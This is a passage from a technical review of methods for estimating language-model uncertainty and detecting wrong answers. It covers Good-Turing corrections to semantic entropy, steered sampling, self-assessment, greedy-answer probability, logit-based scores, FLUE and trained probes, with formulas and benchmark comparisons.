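Ecologists have a similar problem when they use a limited number of sightings to estimate how many species live in a forest. If many species appear only once, there are probably others that nobody has seen. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the meanings of a model's answers. Like the discrete version of semantic entropy, the method needs only the text of the answers and an entailment classifier.

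If n answers fall into k groups, and f₁ of those groups contain a single answer, the Good-Turing estimate of the total number of meanings (the "semantic alphabet size") is

S = k × n / (n − f₁)

If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning, the estimated number of distinct meanings is 3.3. If they fall into groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the estimate is 8.3, because four of the five meanings appeared only once.

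The Chao-Shen formula, also from ecology, then corrects the entropy. It multiplies each group's share by the estimated coverage, k / S, to leave some probability for unseen meanings. It then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning of that probability would appear in the sample, which gives rare meanings more weight. The entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06 for groups of 6, 3 and 1, and from 1.23 to 1.84 for groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

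The Good-Turing estimate is undefined when every answer has a different meaning. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a "soft count" of meanings, which uses the entailment probabilities between answers instead of sorting them into strict groups. Their hybrid estimate is the larger of the two numbers, or the soft count alone if all the answers differ in meaning.

They tested five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, including POTATO, whose questions have up to 722 acceptable answers. They compared each estimate from ten samples per question with a probability-weighted semantic entropy from 100 samples. The hybrid correction had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and reduced the average squared error from 1.04 to 0.51. But a squared error of 0.51 means a typical error of about 0.7 nats, which is large next to an entropy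 of 0.90. On average, the correction was also closer to the 100-sample value than the counting formula was at a range of other sample sizes.

Two estimates of the number of meanings, including the hybrid, ranked above all but one of the other text-only methods at detecting wrong answers. That comparison used ten samples throughout, so it doesn't show that the correction reduces the number of samples needed. With only two samples, the Good-Turing formula changes nothing if the answers agree, because no meaning appears exactly once, and it is undefined if they differ. The correction is also sensitive to grouping mistakes. If the classifier wrongly separates "1998" from "1 October 1998", it creates a group of one, which raises the formula's estimate of unseen meanings.

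Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, take the opposite approach and treat rare answers as noise. They generate ten answers, keep only those above a probability threshold, and use the probabilities of those answers to compute a lower bound on the entropy. On TriviaQA, their score averaged an AUROC of 0.78 over five models, compared with 0.67 for semantic entropy and 0.78 for semantic density, another method based on similarity of meaning. The comparison may have disadvantaged semantic entropy, because they generated its answers with a form of beam search, which does not draw answers in proportion to their probability. For two of the five models, their score did no better than the probability of the single most likely answer, so detecting errors well evidently does not require an accurate entropy estimate.

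### Steering the model towards new meanings

Ordinary sampling often repeats the most likely meaning. Aichberger and colleagues point out in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) that it finds different meanings only by chance. They instead replace an informative word in a finished answer and let the model continue from there.

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, steer the model at every token instead. Before the model picks a token, an entailment classifier estimates how similar the partial answer would be to each earlier answer if it continued with that token. The method then lowers the token's probability according to the closest match:

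log q = log p − λ × (highest similarity to an earlier answer)

Here p is the model's own probability, q is the steered probability before rescaling, and λ is the steering strength. Park and Cho retrained 0.3% of the classifier's parameters to handle unfinished sentences.

Steered answers overrepresent unusual meanings, so the method gives each answer a weight of p / q, using the probabilities of the whole answer. Suppose steering made the three meanings from the first example equally likely, each with a single wording, and a sample of three contained one of each. Counting them equally would give an entropy of 1.10. The weights are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and dividing them by their total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the true distribution. Real samples rarely match the steered distribution this exactly, and uneven weights make the estimate noisier. Park and Cho report that the effective sample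 size stayed above 40% of the actual one, so 16 steered answers could carry only as much information as six or seven independent ones. They add a correction to reduce the noise, but the printed formula subtracts a term that always equals zero.

Park and Cho tested four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on CoQA, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. With 16 answers per question, steering raised the average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.82 and beat ordinary sampling in all 15 combinations tested. Its advantage over Aichberger and colleagues' method was smaller, and it did slightly worse on two combinations. They give no AUROC results for smaller samples, so the test shows that steering improves detection with 16 answers, but not how many fewer answers it would need to match ordinary sampling.

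Steering can also produce nonsense. When Llama 3 was asked for one way to measure the Hubble constant, its eight ordinary answers covered two methods. Eight steered answers added a third, the cosmic microwave background, but four of them were nonsensical, including "Find the word answer (WA). I think. Haha". The weights reduce the influence of such answers, but generating them still uses compute.

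For long answers, the entailment checks take more computation than writing the answers. If the method considers 20 candidate tokens at each step, ten answers of 200 tokens require 360,000 checks, compared with at most 90 for ordinary semantic entropy. By the same rough arithmetic as for the ordinary checks, that is about 300 times the computation needed to write the ten answers with a 70-billion-parameter model. The model must also write the answers one after another, since each depends on the earlier ones. Steering can therefore get more information from each sample, but it is unlikely to reduce total computation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, combine guided exploration of meanings with an adaptive Bayesian estimate.

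### Having the model judge its own answers

In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) use sampled answers as options in a multiple-choice question. They generate the answer they want to score by greedy decoding, then sample a few more at a temperature of 0.5. An entailment classifier groups the answers, using a looser rule than two-way entailment. They then give the model the original question with one option per group, plus "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to the option containing the greedy answer. This last step needs only one output token.

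Cao and colleagues tested seven Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether answers were correct. The table shows the average AUROC across the seven models on TriviaQA (TQA) and Natural Questions (NQ). It includes the soft count of meanings that McCabe and colleagues use in their hybrid estimate.

| Extra answers | Self-assessment, TQA | Self-assessment, NQ | Semantic entropy, TQA | Semantic entropy, NQ | Soft count, TQA | Soft count, NQ |
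| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.924 | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.730 | 0.824 | 0.764 |
| 4 | 0.929 | 0.840 | 0.833 | 0.760 | 0.850 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 0.932 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.775 | 0.869 | 0.791 |
| 16 | 0.934 | 0.843 | 0.862 | 0.786 | 0.878 | 0.797 |

Self-assessment with two extra answers did better than semantic entropy with sixteen. It also did better on one-sentence summaries of news articles, where its average AUROC with eight extra answers was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for semantic entropy. For every model on both question datasets, its scores were closer to real probabilities than those of the three other methods in the calibration test.

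Grouping the answers is essential because otherwise several options can mean the same thing and split the probability between them. When Cao and colleagues listed every sampled answer as a separate option, the AUROC of Qwen2.5-32B on Natural Questions fell from 0.85 to 0.74, below the 0.79 the model scored when it judged a single answer with no alternatives.

Self-assessment can give two questions different scores even when all the sampled answers to each agree, which count-based entropy cannot do. But the model is judging its own answers, so it may approve a mistake that it makes consistently. The method also needs token probabilities. Cao and colleagues used base versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, so the results may differ for chat models, whose answers tend to vary less.

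### How quickly the returns fall off

In tests by Cao and colleagues, most of the benefit of sampling came from the first two extra answers. Judging the greedy answer alone gave an average AUROC of 0.840 on TriviaQA and 0.728 on Natural Questions. Two extra answers raised these by 0.085 and 0.109, and the next fourteen added only 0.010 and 0.006. Semantic entropy improved more slowly, gaining 0.078 and 0.056 between two and sixteen extra answers.

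The Bayesian estimate also has diminishing returns. Its average AUROC rose by 0.046 with the second sample, by about 0.011 per sample from the second to the fifth, and by 0.003 per sample from the fifth to the tenth. More samples can also make a score worse. For Gemma-3-27B on Natural Questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.725 with two extra answers to 0.710 with sixteen. These results are all for models answering without a long reasoning trace, and reasoning models may differ.

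For some questions, extra samples may not be worth the compute. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the probability of the greedy answer had an average AUROC of 0.884 on TriviaQA, higher than semantic entropy with sixteen extra answers. On Natural Questions it scored 0.756, about the same as semantic entropy with four.

Any method that compares answers needs at least two generations. Even the Bayesian tests with "one sample" used two per question, because they scored a separate answer generated at a low temperature. Clustered self-assessment with two extra answers uses three. At the list prices used earlier, and with a shared prompt, two generations cost 1.3 times as much as one in the document example, and three cost 1.7 times as much. In the reasoning example, two cost about twice as much as one, and three cost about three times as much. A service can average fewer than two generations per question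 only by skipping the extra samples on some questions or by using a score that needs just one answer.

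## Scores computed from a single answer without training

A model computes token probabilities as it writes an answer, and a service can turn them into an uncertainty score with almost no further computation. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) point out that many well-known studies of sampling, including those of Kuhn, Farquhar and Kossen, left the plain probability of a single answer out of their comparisons. In studies that include it, it often does as well as scores based on ten samples, although the evidence is weaker for full-sentence answers.

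### How much of the answer a score needs

Zhu and colleagues classify uncertainty scores by how much text the model must generate. In this table, T is the length of an answer in tokens.

| What the score uses | Tokens the model writes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R complete answers | about R × T | Semantic entropy |
| One complete answer | T | Probability of the answer |
| The first τ tokens of an answer | τ | Logit Magnitude with early stopping |
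| The prompt alone | 0 | MetaUE, a small trained predictor |

They also work out how much a score loses by stopping early. An ideal estimator would give the true probability that the answer will turn out wrong, given the text so far, and each new token would change its estimate. The expected loss from stopping at token τ is the expected sum of the squares of the later changes. If the estimate would have moved from 0.30 to 0.35 and then to 0.33, the missed changes contribute 0.0025 and 0.0004. So stopping early does little harm if the rest of the answer is predictable, even if it is long.

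Scores used in practice are imperfect estimators, and some get worse as the answer continues because tokens unrelated to its correctness dilute the effect of the few that are relevant.

### The probability of the greedy answer

Aichberger and colleagues derive their score from scoring rules, which are penalties for probability forecasts. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of p pays −ln p. If the outcomes are answers drawn from the model itself, the expected penalty is the entropy of its answers:

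expected logarithmic penalty = Σ p(y) × (−ln p(y))

The sum runs over every possible answer y. Nobody can list them all, so researchers estimate the sum from samples.

The zero-one rule is simpler. The penalty is 0 if the drawn answer is the model's most likely answer, y\*, and 1 if it is any other. The expected penalty is then

expected zero-one penalty = 1 − p(y\*)

The zero-one penalty is one minus the probability of the most likely answer, so estimating it doesn't require averaging over samples. If three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 and the zero-one penalty is 0.4. If the remaining 0.4 were spread evenly over a hundred answers, the entropy would rise to 2.52 but the penalty would still be 0.4. The penalty is much easier to estimate than entropy, but it ignores how the remaining probability is distributed.

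Finding the most likely answer is still a problem, because it would mean searching all possible answers. Aichberger and colleagues use greedy decoding as an approximation. They call the resulting score G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

G-NLL = −Σₜ ln (highest token probability at step t)

Taking the logarithm does not change the ranking of questions. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is 0.68 and its G-NLL is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.38.

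Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "Paris" with probability 0.4. "Paris" ends the answer, while "The" has two equally likely continuations. Greedy decoding picks "The" and returns an answer with probability 0.3, although "Paris" has probability 0.4. To see how often this matters, Aichberger and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial distributions with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers of four tokens, which is small enough to check every answer. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates varied widely even with many samples.

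Like any probability of a string, the score also counts only one wording of the answer, as described earlier. A score for meanings would use the probability of the most likely meaning, but estimating that again takes several samples. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues try to avoid the extra sampling by grouping tokens, using information about meaning that the model already contains.

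Aichberger and colleagues also advise against correcting for length. One common correction is perplexity, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) defines as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a ten-token sentence answers a question with a name. The name is one token with a probability of 0.5, and the other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99. The sentence's total negative log-probability is 0.78 and its average is 0.08. A three-token answer with a probability of 0.9 for each token has a total of 0.32 and an average of 0.11. The average ranks the sentence as more certain, even though the model gave the name a probability of only 0.5. Without a correction, however, long answers look uncertain just because they are long.

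### How G-NLL compares with ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and on Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, which uses a different architecture. They used two versions of each model, one only pretrained on text and one further trained to follow instructions. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP, once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. The researchers compared G-NLL with five entropy scores, including three versions of semantic entropy, each computed from ten samples at the temperature that worked best on separate questions.

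The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three datasets. For the sampling scores, it gives the best of the five in each case. An overlap measure graded the short answers, and Llama 3.1-70B graded the sentences.

| Model | Short: G-NLL | Short: best sampling score | Sentence: G-NLL | Sentence: best sampling score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, pretrained | 0.824 | 0.804 | 0.649 | 0.600 |
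| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.838 | 0.814 | 0.615 | 0.609 |
| Llama 70B, pretrained | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.649 | 0.571 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.792 | 0.799 | 0.562 | 0.600 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, pretrained | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.612 | 0.624 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.615 | 0.629 |

They also had Llama grade the short answers, for 18 comparisons in all. G-NLL won 13 of them, five by a statistically significant margin. It averaged 0.721 overall, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the sampling scores. Picking the best sampling score separately for each row favours sampling, since a service would have to choose one score in advance.

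Sampling won all three comparisons on the instruction-tuned 70B model, which is the closest of the six to the models that companies deploy. The gaps on short answers were 0.007 and 0.010, within the margin of error. The gap on full sentences was 0.038, about twice its standard error, so it is more likely to be real. G-NLL won only three of the six comparisons on full sentences, and no method did well on them.

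The results for short answers agree with the tests of clustered self-assessment, where the probability of the greedy answer also beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA.

G-NLL avoids extra generation only if the user receives the greedy answer. When Aichberger and colleagues used the probability of a randomly sampled answer instead, the AUROC on TriviaQA fell clearly. A chat service that samples its replies would therefore have to switch to greedy decoding or generate a second answer for the score. Beam search, which follows several candidate answers at once to find a more probable one, improved only slightly on greedy decoding and takes several times the computation. G-NLL also requires access to the token probabilities.

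G-NLL and semantic entropy both leave out the second term of the full derivation, which measures how far the model's distribution might be from the true one, because computing it would require comparing many possible versions of the model. As a result, both methods give a low uncertainty score to a mistake that the model makes with high probability.

### When the answer is a function call

In function calling, a language model receives a list of available functions and writes a structured request to one of them, for example to transfer money or delete a record. A wrong call can do irreversible damage, so calls have to be checked before they run. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested how well uncertainty scores identify wrong calls. They used eight Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and about 1,000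 requests from a public benchmark. Some requests needed one call and others several, and some came with functions that were irrelevant to the task.

G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.76 over all these requests, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy with ten samples at a temperature of 1. Ye and colleagues grouped the samples by exact text because the entailment classifier worked badly on code.

Samples of a function call differ very little. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions, and the samples formed an average of 3.4 groups, compared with 6.4. In one example, a Qwen model wrongly added the argument "year=1882" to an otherwise correct call, and all its samples had the same meaning as the greedy call, so semantic entropy was zero. If the model gives a wrong argument a probability of 0.9, all ten out of ten samples will contain it 35% of the time,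 but G-NLL will still reflect the 0.9 probability.

Ye and colleagues then adapted both methods to code. Grouping samples by their parsed structure, so that argument order does not matter, improved semantic entropy to 0.74. Ignoring tokens that the syntax dictates, such as brackets, improved G-NLL to 0.78, though the gain was not statistically significant across models. Semantic entropy matched plain G-NLL when they raised the temperature to 1.5 or drew 30 samples. It still did worse when the test included requests that none of the available functions could satisfy.

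In the same test, the choice of score mattered more when different types of request were mixed. On each type separately, the average log-probability per token did nearly as well as the sum, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.76. When Ye and colleagues mixed the types, the average fell to 0.71 while the sum stayed at 0.76. Longer calls were wrong more often in the mixture, and averaging removes the information about length. The mixed result is the relevant one for a service that applies one threshold to all its traffic.

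For requests that needed several calls and offered unnecessary functions, withholding the 30% of calls with the highest scores on the version of G-NLL adapted to code raised accuracy on the remaining calls from 79% to 86%. At the same withholding rate, semantic entropy with structural grouping did slightly better than plain G-NLL and about as well as the adapted version. So the main advantage of using a single answer here is that it gives similar reliability with a tenth of the generation.

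G-NLL was less accurate as an estimate of the probability that a call was correct. The models' calls were correct more often than their total probability implied, and the probability of the least certain token in the call was closer to the actual rate of correct calls. A fitted conversion can correct this without changing the ranking of the calls.

### Raw scores and stopping early

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the result. In a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 2 and 0. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that the overall level of the logits might contain useful information that softmax removes.

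Logit Magnitude takes the K largest logits at each step, ignores any negative ones, and combines the rest into one score for the token. The paper describes the last step inconsistently. Its text describes an L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which would give 5 for logits of 4 and 3. The printed formula takes the square root of each square before adding, which gives 7. The two versions can rank tokens differently, and the paper's algorithm only refers back to the formula.

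A higher magnitude means more uncertainty, which is surprising because Zhu and colleagues describe large logits as strong evidence. A plot in their appendix supports this direction for Gemma and Qwen models on emrQA, a set of questions about medical records, where the worst tenth of answers had higher magnitudes than the best tenth. One possible reason is that the total over K candidates is large when many tokens have high logits at once, but the paper does not establish this.

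The score for the whole answer is the average of its M highest token scores, which keeps routine tokens from diluting the important ones. It can be computed before the answer ends by keeping a list of the M highest token scores so far and stopping when no new token has entered the list for W tokens in a row. Zhu and colleagues suggest an M of 5 or 10 and a W of about twice M. With M = 5 and W = 10, the procedure can stop after 15 tokens at the earliest.

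They tested the method on emrQA and on two sets of questions about passages, CoQA and NewsQA. For Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, these were the AUROCs:

| Dataset | Logit Magnitude, early stop | Semantic entropy | Tokens, early stop | Tokens, full answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsQA | 0.750 | 0.761 | 11.7 | 15.7 |
| emrQA | 0.770 | 0.667 | 38.2 | 43.3 |

Stopping early barely reduced reliability. On CoQA, the AUROC was 0.791 with early stopping and 0.793 with the full answer. But because the answers were short, early stopping saved only 12–25% of the tokens across Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-4B. It saves tokens only if the service abandons the answer. If the user is going to read it anyway, the model has to write the rest, and the benefit is an earlier warning. The potential saving would be much larger with answers of several hundred tokens, but Zhu and colleagues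 did not test long texts. Even among these short answers, the best M varied from between 1 and 5 on NewsQA to between 20 and 50 on emrQA.

On larger Gemma4 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion parameters, Logit Magnitude was the best or nearly the best single-answer score in most cases. It failed with Llama 3 on emrQA, where the magnitudes for good and bad answers were almost the same. When each score was used to reject doubtful answers, average accuracy was about 0.55 with Logit Magnitude and 0.60 with self-certainty, another single-answer score, for both the 3B and 8B versions. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama 3's further training on human preferences, which they think pushes its logits to extreme values for both right and wrong answers. They report that newer models do not have this problem, but a service operator would have to check each model used.

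### Asking the model whether it is right

Another option is to show the model its own answer and ask whether the answer is true. The score, called p(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" as its next token. Computing it takes one additional forward pass over the text the model has not yet processed, and does not require generating a second answer.

If the server still has the keys and values for the prompt and the answer, it only has to process the added question. A developer who sends a new request without caching pays to process everything again. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, with 50 tokens of instructions, the new request adds about $0.018 to the $0.024 for the document example. For the reasoning example, it adds $0.042 to the $0.202 if it includes the whole trace, which is still far less than the price of ten more traces.

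Results for p(True) vary more between models than those for any other method here. *FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tested it on eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.87 for Vicuna 7B and 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.56 for Llama 2 70B and 0.52 for Llama 2 13B, which is hardly better than chance. On the maths problems in SVAMP, it averaged 0.58, compared with 0.87 for semantic entropy. In the function-calling tests, it scored lower than G-NLL on every type of request, with 0.68 against 0.76 overall.

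Farquhar and colleagues expected self-evaluation to improve as models got larger. The recent Qwen and Gemma models in the tests of clustered self-assessment do seem to be better at it, but the Llama 2 results show that size alone does not make a model good at evaluating its own answers.

### Randomness inside one forward pass

Gao and colleagues' method, FLUE, is designed to get the effect of several samples from a single run of the network. It builds on Monte Carlo dropout, an older technique that runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output changes. For a large language model, those repeated runs take as much computation as repeated sampling.

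Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a vector of internal activations, for every token. In the upper layers these vectors are often very similar. FLUE selects a run of consecutive layers whose hidden states have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with each other (1 means that they point in the same direction). At each token, it mixes the hidden states of those layers using random weights that add up to 1. It does this ten times with new weights, passes the ten mixtures through the model's output layer, and measures how spread out the results are. The layers before the output layer, where running the model takes the most computation, run only once.

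FLUE gives every token a score. To score the whole answer, Gao and colleagues feed the token scores into a small additional network that learns how uncertainty builds up over a sequence. The random mixing needs no training, but the network does, so FLUE is only partly training-free.

Averaged over the eight models, FLUE and semantic entropy had these AUROCs:

| Dataset | FLUE | Semantic entropy |
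| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.767 |
| Natural Questions | 0.775 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD | 0.800 | 0.754 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 0.770 | 0.869 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.807 | 0.867 |

In a timing test with Llama 2 7B on questions from SQuAD, FLUE took 15 minutes and semantic entropy with ten samples took 76 minutes. The two methods had similar average AUROCs. But on Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model tested, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than FLUE on all five datasets, and FLUE reached only 0.58 on both SQuAD and BioASQ.

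Gao and colleagues prove that FLUE matches Monte Carlo dropout in the limit where the selected layers point in exactly the same direction and the random weights become equal. In that limit the ten mixtures are identical, so there is no disagreement to measure. The case for FLUE therefore rests on its test results, which are weakest for the newest model.

### Combining several scores

Since each of these scores uses different information about the same answer, a service can combine several of them. *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, 2024), an Apple study, compared methods in 72 settings, covering six datasets, six models and two ways of writing the prompt. In over 65% of the settings, sampling methods improved the AUROC by at most 0.02 over single-answer methods. The scores were only moderately correlated, so they apparently detect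 different errors. A simple combination of features from one answer matched or beat the best individual methods, including those that need five to ten generations.

Xiong and colleagues found that sampling had a clear advantage only on questions that test knowledge. This conflicts with the results for G-NLL, which did particularly well on short answers to trivia questions and Google queries. The two studies used different models and prompts, and G-NLL's lead over sampling on those answers was mostly around 0.02, small enough that such differences could reverse it. A service that mainly answers factual questions would still need to compare the methods directly on its own model and queries.

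## Heads and probes trained on labelled errors

A language model's hidden states contain several thousand numbers per layer for each token, and a small classifier called a probe can use them to predict whether an answer is wrong. Running a probe takes little computation because the model has already produced the hidden states while writing the answer. Collecting enough answers marked right or wrong to train the probe takes much more work. Trained probes often detect errors better than semantic entropy on questions similar to their training data, but they can become much less reliable on other kinds of question.

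### How a probe learns to recognise errors

To train a probe, researchers have a model answer a few thousand questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save a hidden state for each one, for example from a middle layer at the last token. The simplest probe is logistic regression:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that wrong answers get high probabilities and right answers get low ones. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, scoring an answer takes about 4,096 multiplications, while generating each token takes billions.

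Azaria and Mitchell proposed one of the first such probes, SAPLMA, in 2023. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small neural network trained on activations from various layers to detect when a model agrees with false statements. Researchers now use the name for several similar designs. Shelmanov and colleagues' version has three layers, while *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses logistic regression on a single hidden state.

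A probe may need only a very simple pattern to detect wrong answers. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, subtracted the average hidden state of right answers from that of wrong answers. If right answers averaged (1, 2) and wrong ones (4, 2), the difference would be (3, 0), and only the first number would help tell them apart. Across three models and three datasets, an answer's position along this direction gave an average AUROC of 0.83. Removing the direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance. Logistic regression on the full hidden state, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.95 and did at least as well as twelve more complicated designs.

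But those figures come from prepared pairs of right and wrong texts, not from answers the models wrote themselves, and Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to that setting. Prepared texts can differ in style as well as in truth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested DRIFT, a probe that uses the changes in hidden states between layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on the prepared answers in the HaluEval dataset, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions.

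### The uncertainty head

Shelmanov and colleagues designed a larger predictor, called an uncertainty head, that scores each factual claim in a long answer. The head attaches to a language model whose parameters stay frozen, so the model's answers do not change.

The uncertainty head uses attention weights instead of hidden states. When a model processes a token, each of its attention heads (which are unrelated to the uncertainty head) assigns weights that sum to 1 across the text so far. These weights determine how much information the model draws from each earlier token. Shelmanov and colleagues keep only the weights on the few immediately preceding tokens, and two tokens worked best in their final versions. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so two preceding tokens give 2,048 weights. The uncertainty head also receives the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

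A small network first compresses these numbers into a shorter vector for each token and adds a marker for whether the token belongs to the claim being scored. One or two transformer layers, the kind used in language models, then combine information from across the answer. Finally, the head averages the vectors of the claim's tokens and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the claim is more likely to be false.

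To get training data, Shelmanov and colleagues had each model write 3,300 biographies of fairly well-known people. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims and labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or too general to check. Mistral's biographies contained 57,671 claims, and labelling one model's set cost about $100, or under 0.2 cents per claim. All the model calls for the study cost about $4,000. Training one head took around 150 GPU hours on average, including the search for good settings. GPT-4o also labelled the test claims, so the results measure agreement with GPT-4o's judgements, some of which are presumably wrong.

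*ReProbe* (2025) trains a head of under 10 million parameters to score the steps of a reasoning trace, with labels from either a larger model or the original model itself. If the original model can label its own work, a service could avoid paying for labels from a stronger one.

The uncertainty head has about 10 million parameters, takes up 40 megabytes of GPU memory and adds 4.9% to the time needed to generate and score an answer. That figure excludes the time needed to split the answer into claims. The 800 texts in the timing test contained 18,852 claims, about 24 each. Shelmanov and colleagues argue that a small specialised model could extract the claims with negligible overhead, but they used GPT-4o for this step in their experiments. They also released heads that score individual tokens, which don't require splitting the text into claims.

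The table shows how well the head identified false claims by Mistral 7B after training only on biographies. The scores are PR-AUC, so each row's score is meaningful only in comparison with what random guessing would score on that row. The best untrained method was claim-conditioned probability, which combines token probabilities with an entailment model.

| Subject | Useless score | Best untrained method | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
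| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The head did better than the best untrained method on all seven unseen subjects, and better than SAPLMA on all but landmarks. Adding training data from the other subjects improved the results by at most 0.02. A head trained on English biographies written by Gemma 2 9B also worked on biographies in three other languages. Its PR-AUC was 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, compared with 0.49, 0.44 and 0.31 for the best untrained method. These changes of subject and language are fairly mild, since every test asked for facts about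 a famous person, place, work or event.

Shelmanov and colleagues also trained the same design on other features. On biographies kept out of training, it reached a PR-AUC of 0.64 with attention weights and token probabilities, and 0.58 with hidden states alone. Adding hidden states to the attention features reduced the score to 0.59, probably because the head overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental details of its training examples. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the subject of a text, so a head can learn that claims about certain people or topics tend to be wrong, which doesn't help with new ones. Attention weights describe how strongly the model relates a token to its neighbours, and probably identify the subject less directly. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while some that used attention had not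 begun to overfit after ten.

The main comparison has no baseline that samples several answers. The untrained methods all use a single answer, so the study shows that training helps but does not measure how much reliability is lost by using the head instead of full sampling.

### Comparing probes with repeated sampling

On short answers, a trained probe can predict correctness better than semantic entropy. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) had four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answer TriviaQA questions and then evaluate their own answers. A probe used the activations from this process to predict whether each answer was right. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.74 to 0.83 for the models' own verdicts, p(True). So the activations contained information about correctness that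 was missing from the verdicts. Like p(True), the probe needs an extra prompt after the answer, but no further answers.

Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite in their tests, where a classifier trained on internal activations did worse than semantic entropy. Both the models and the probes were different, so it is hard to say which explains the difference in results.

Dakhmouche and colleagues found a smaller benefit on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the chosen option is already a strong score. With almost 100,000 training questions, a probe on hidden states raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.809 to 0.811 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.791 to 0.795 for Ministral 8B.

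Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a much larger advantage for probes. Across twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters, SAPLMA averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions among ten samples, averaged 0.56. But SelfCheckGPT barely beat chance here, and semantic entropy did much better in the other tests, so SelfCheckGPT is a poor measure of what full sampling can do. A simple text comparison with no access to the model also reached 0.77 on HaluBench, so part of the probes' score may come from wording.

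### Finding invented names and dates in long answers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) included semantic entropy in a test on long answers. Its probes are designed to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it, without first splitting the text into claims.

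The researchers collected more than 20,000 prompts on subjects including medicine, law, biography and academic research, and had the models write detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. For training, the researchers counted the last two as invented. They discarded any entity that did not appear word for word in the answer, in case Claude had made it up.

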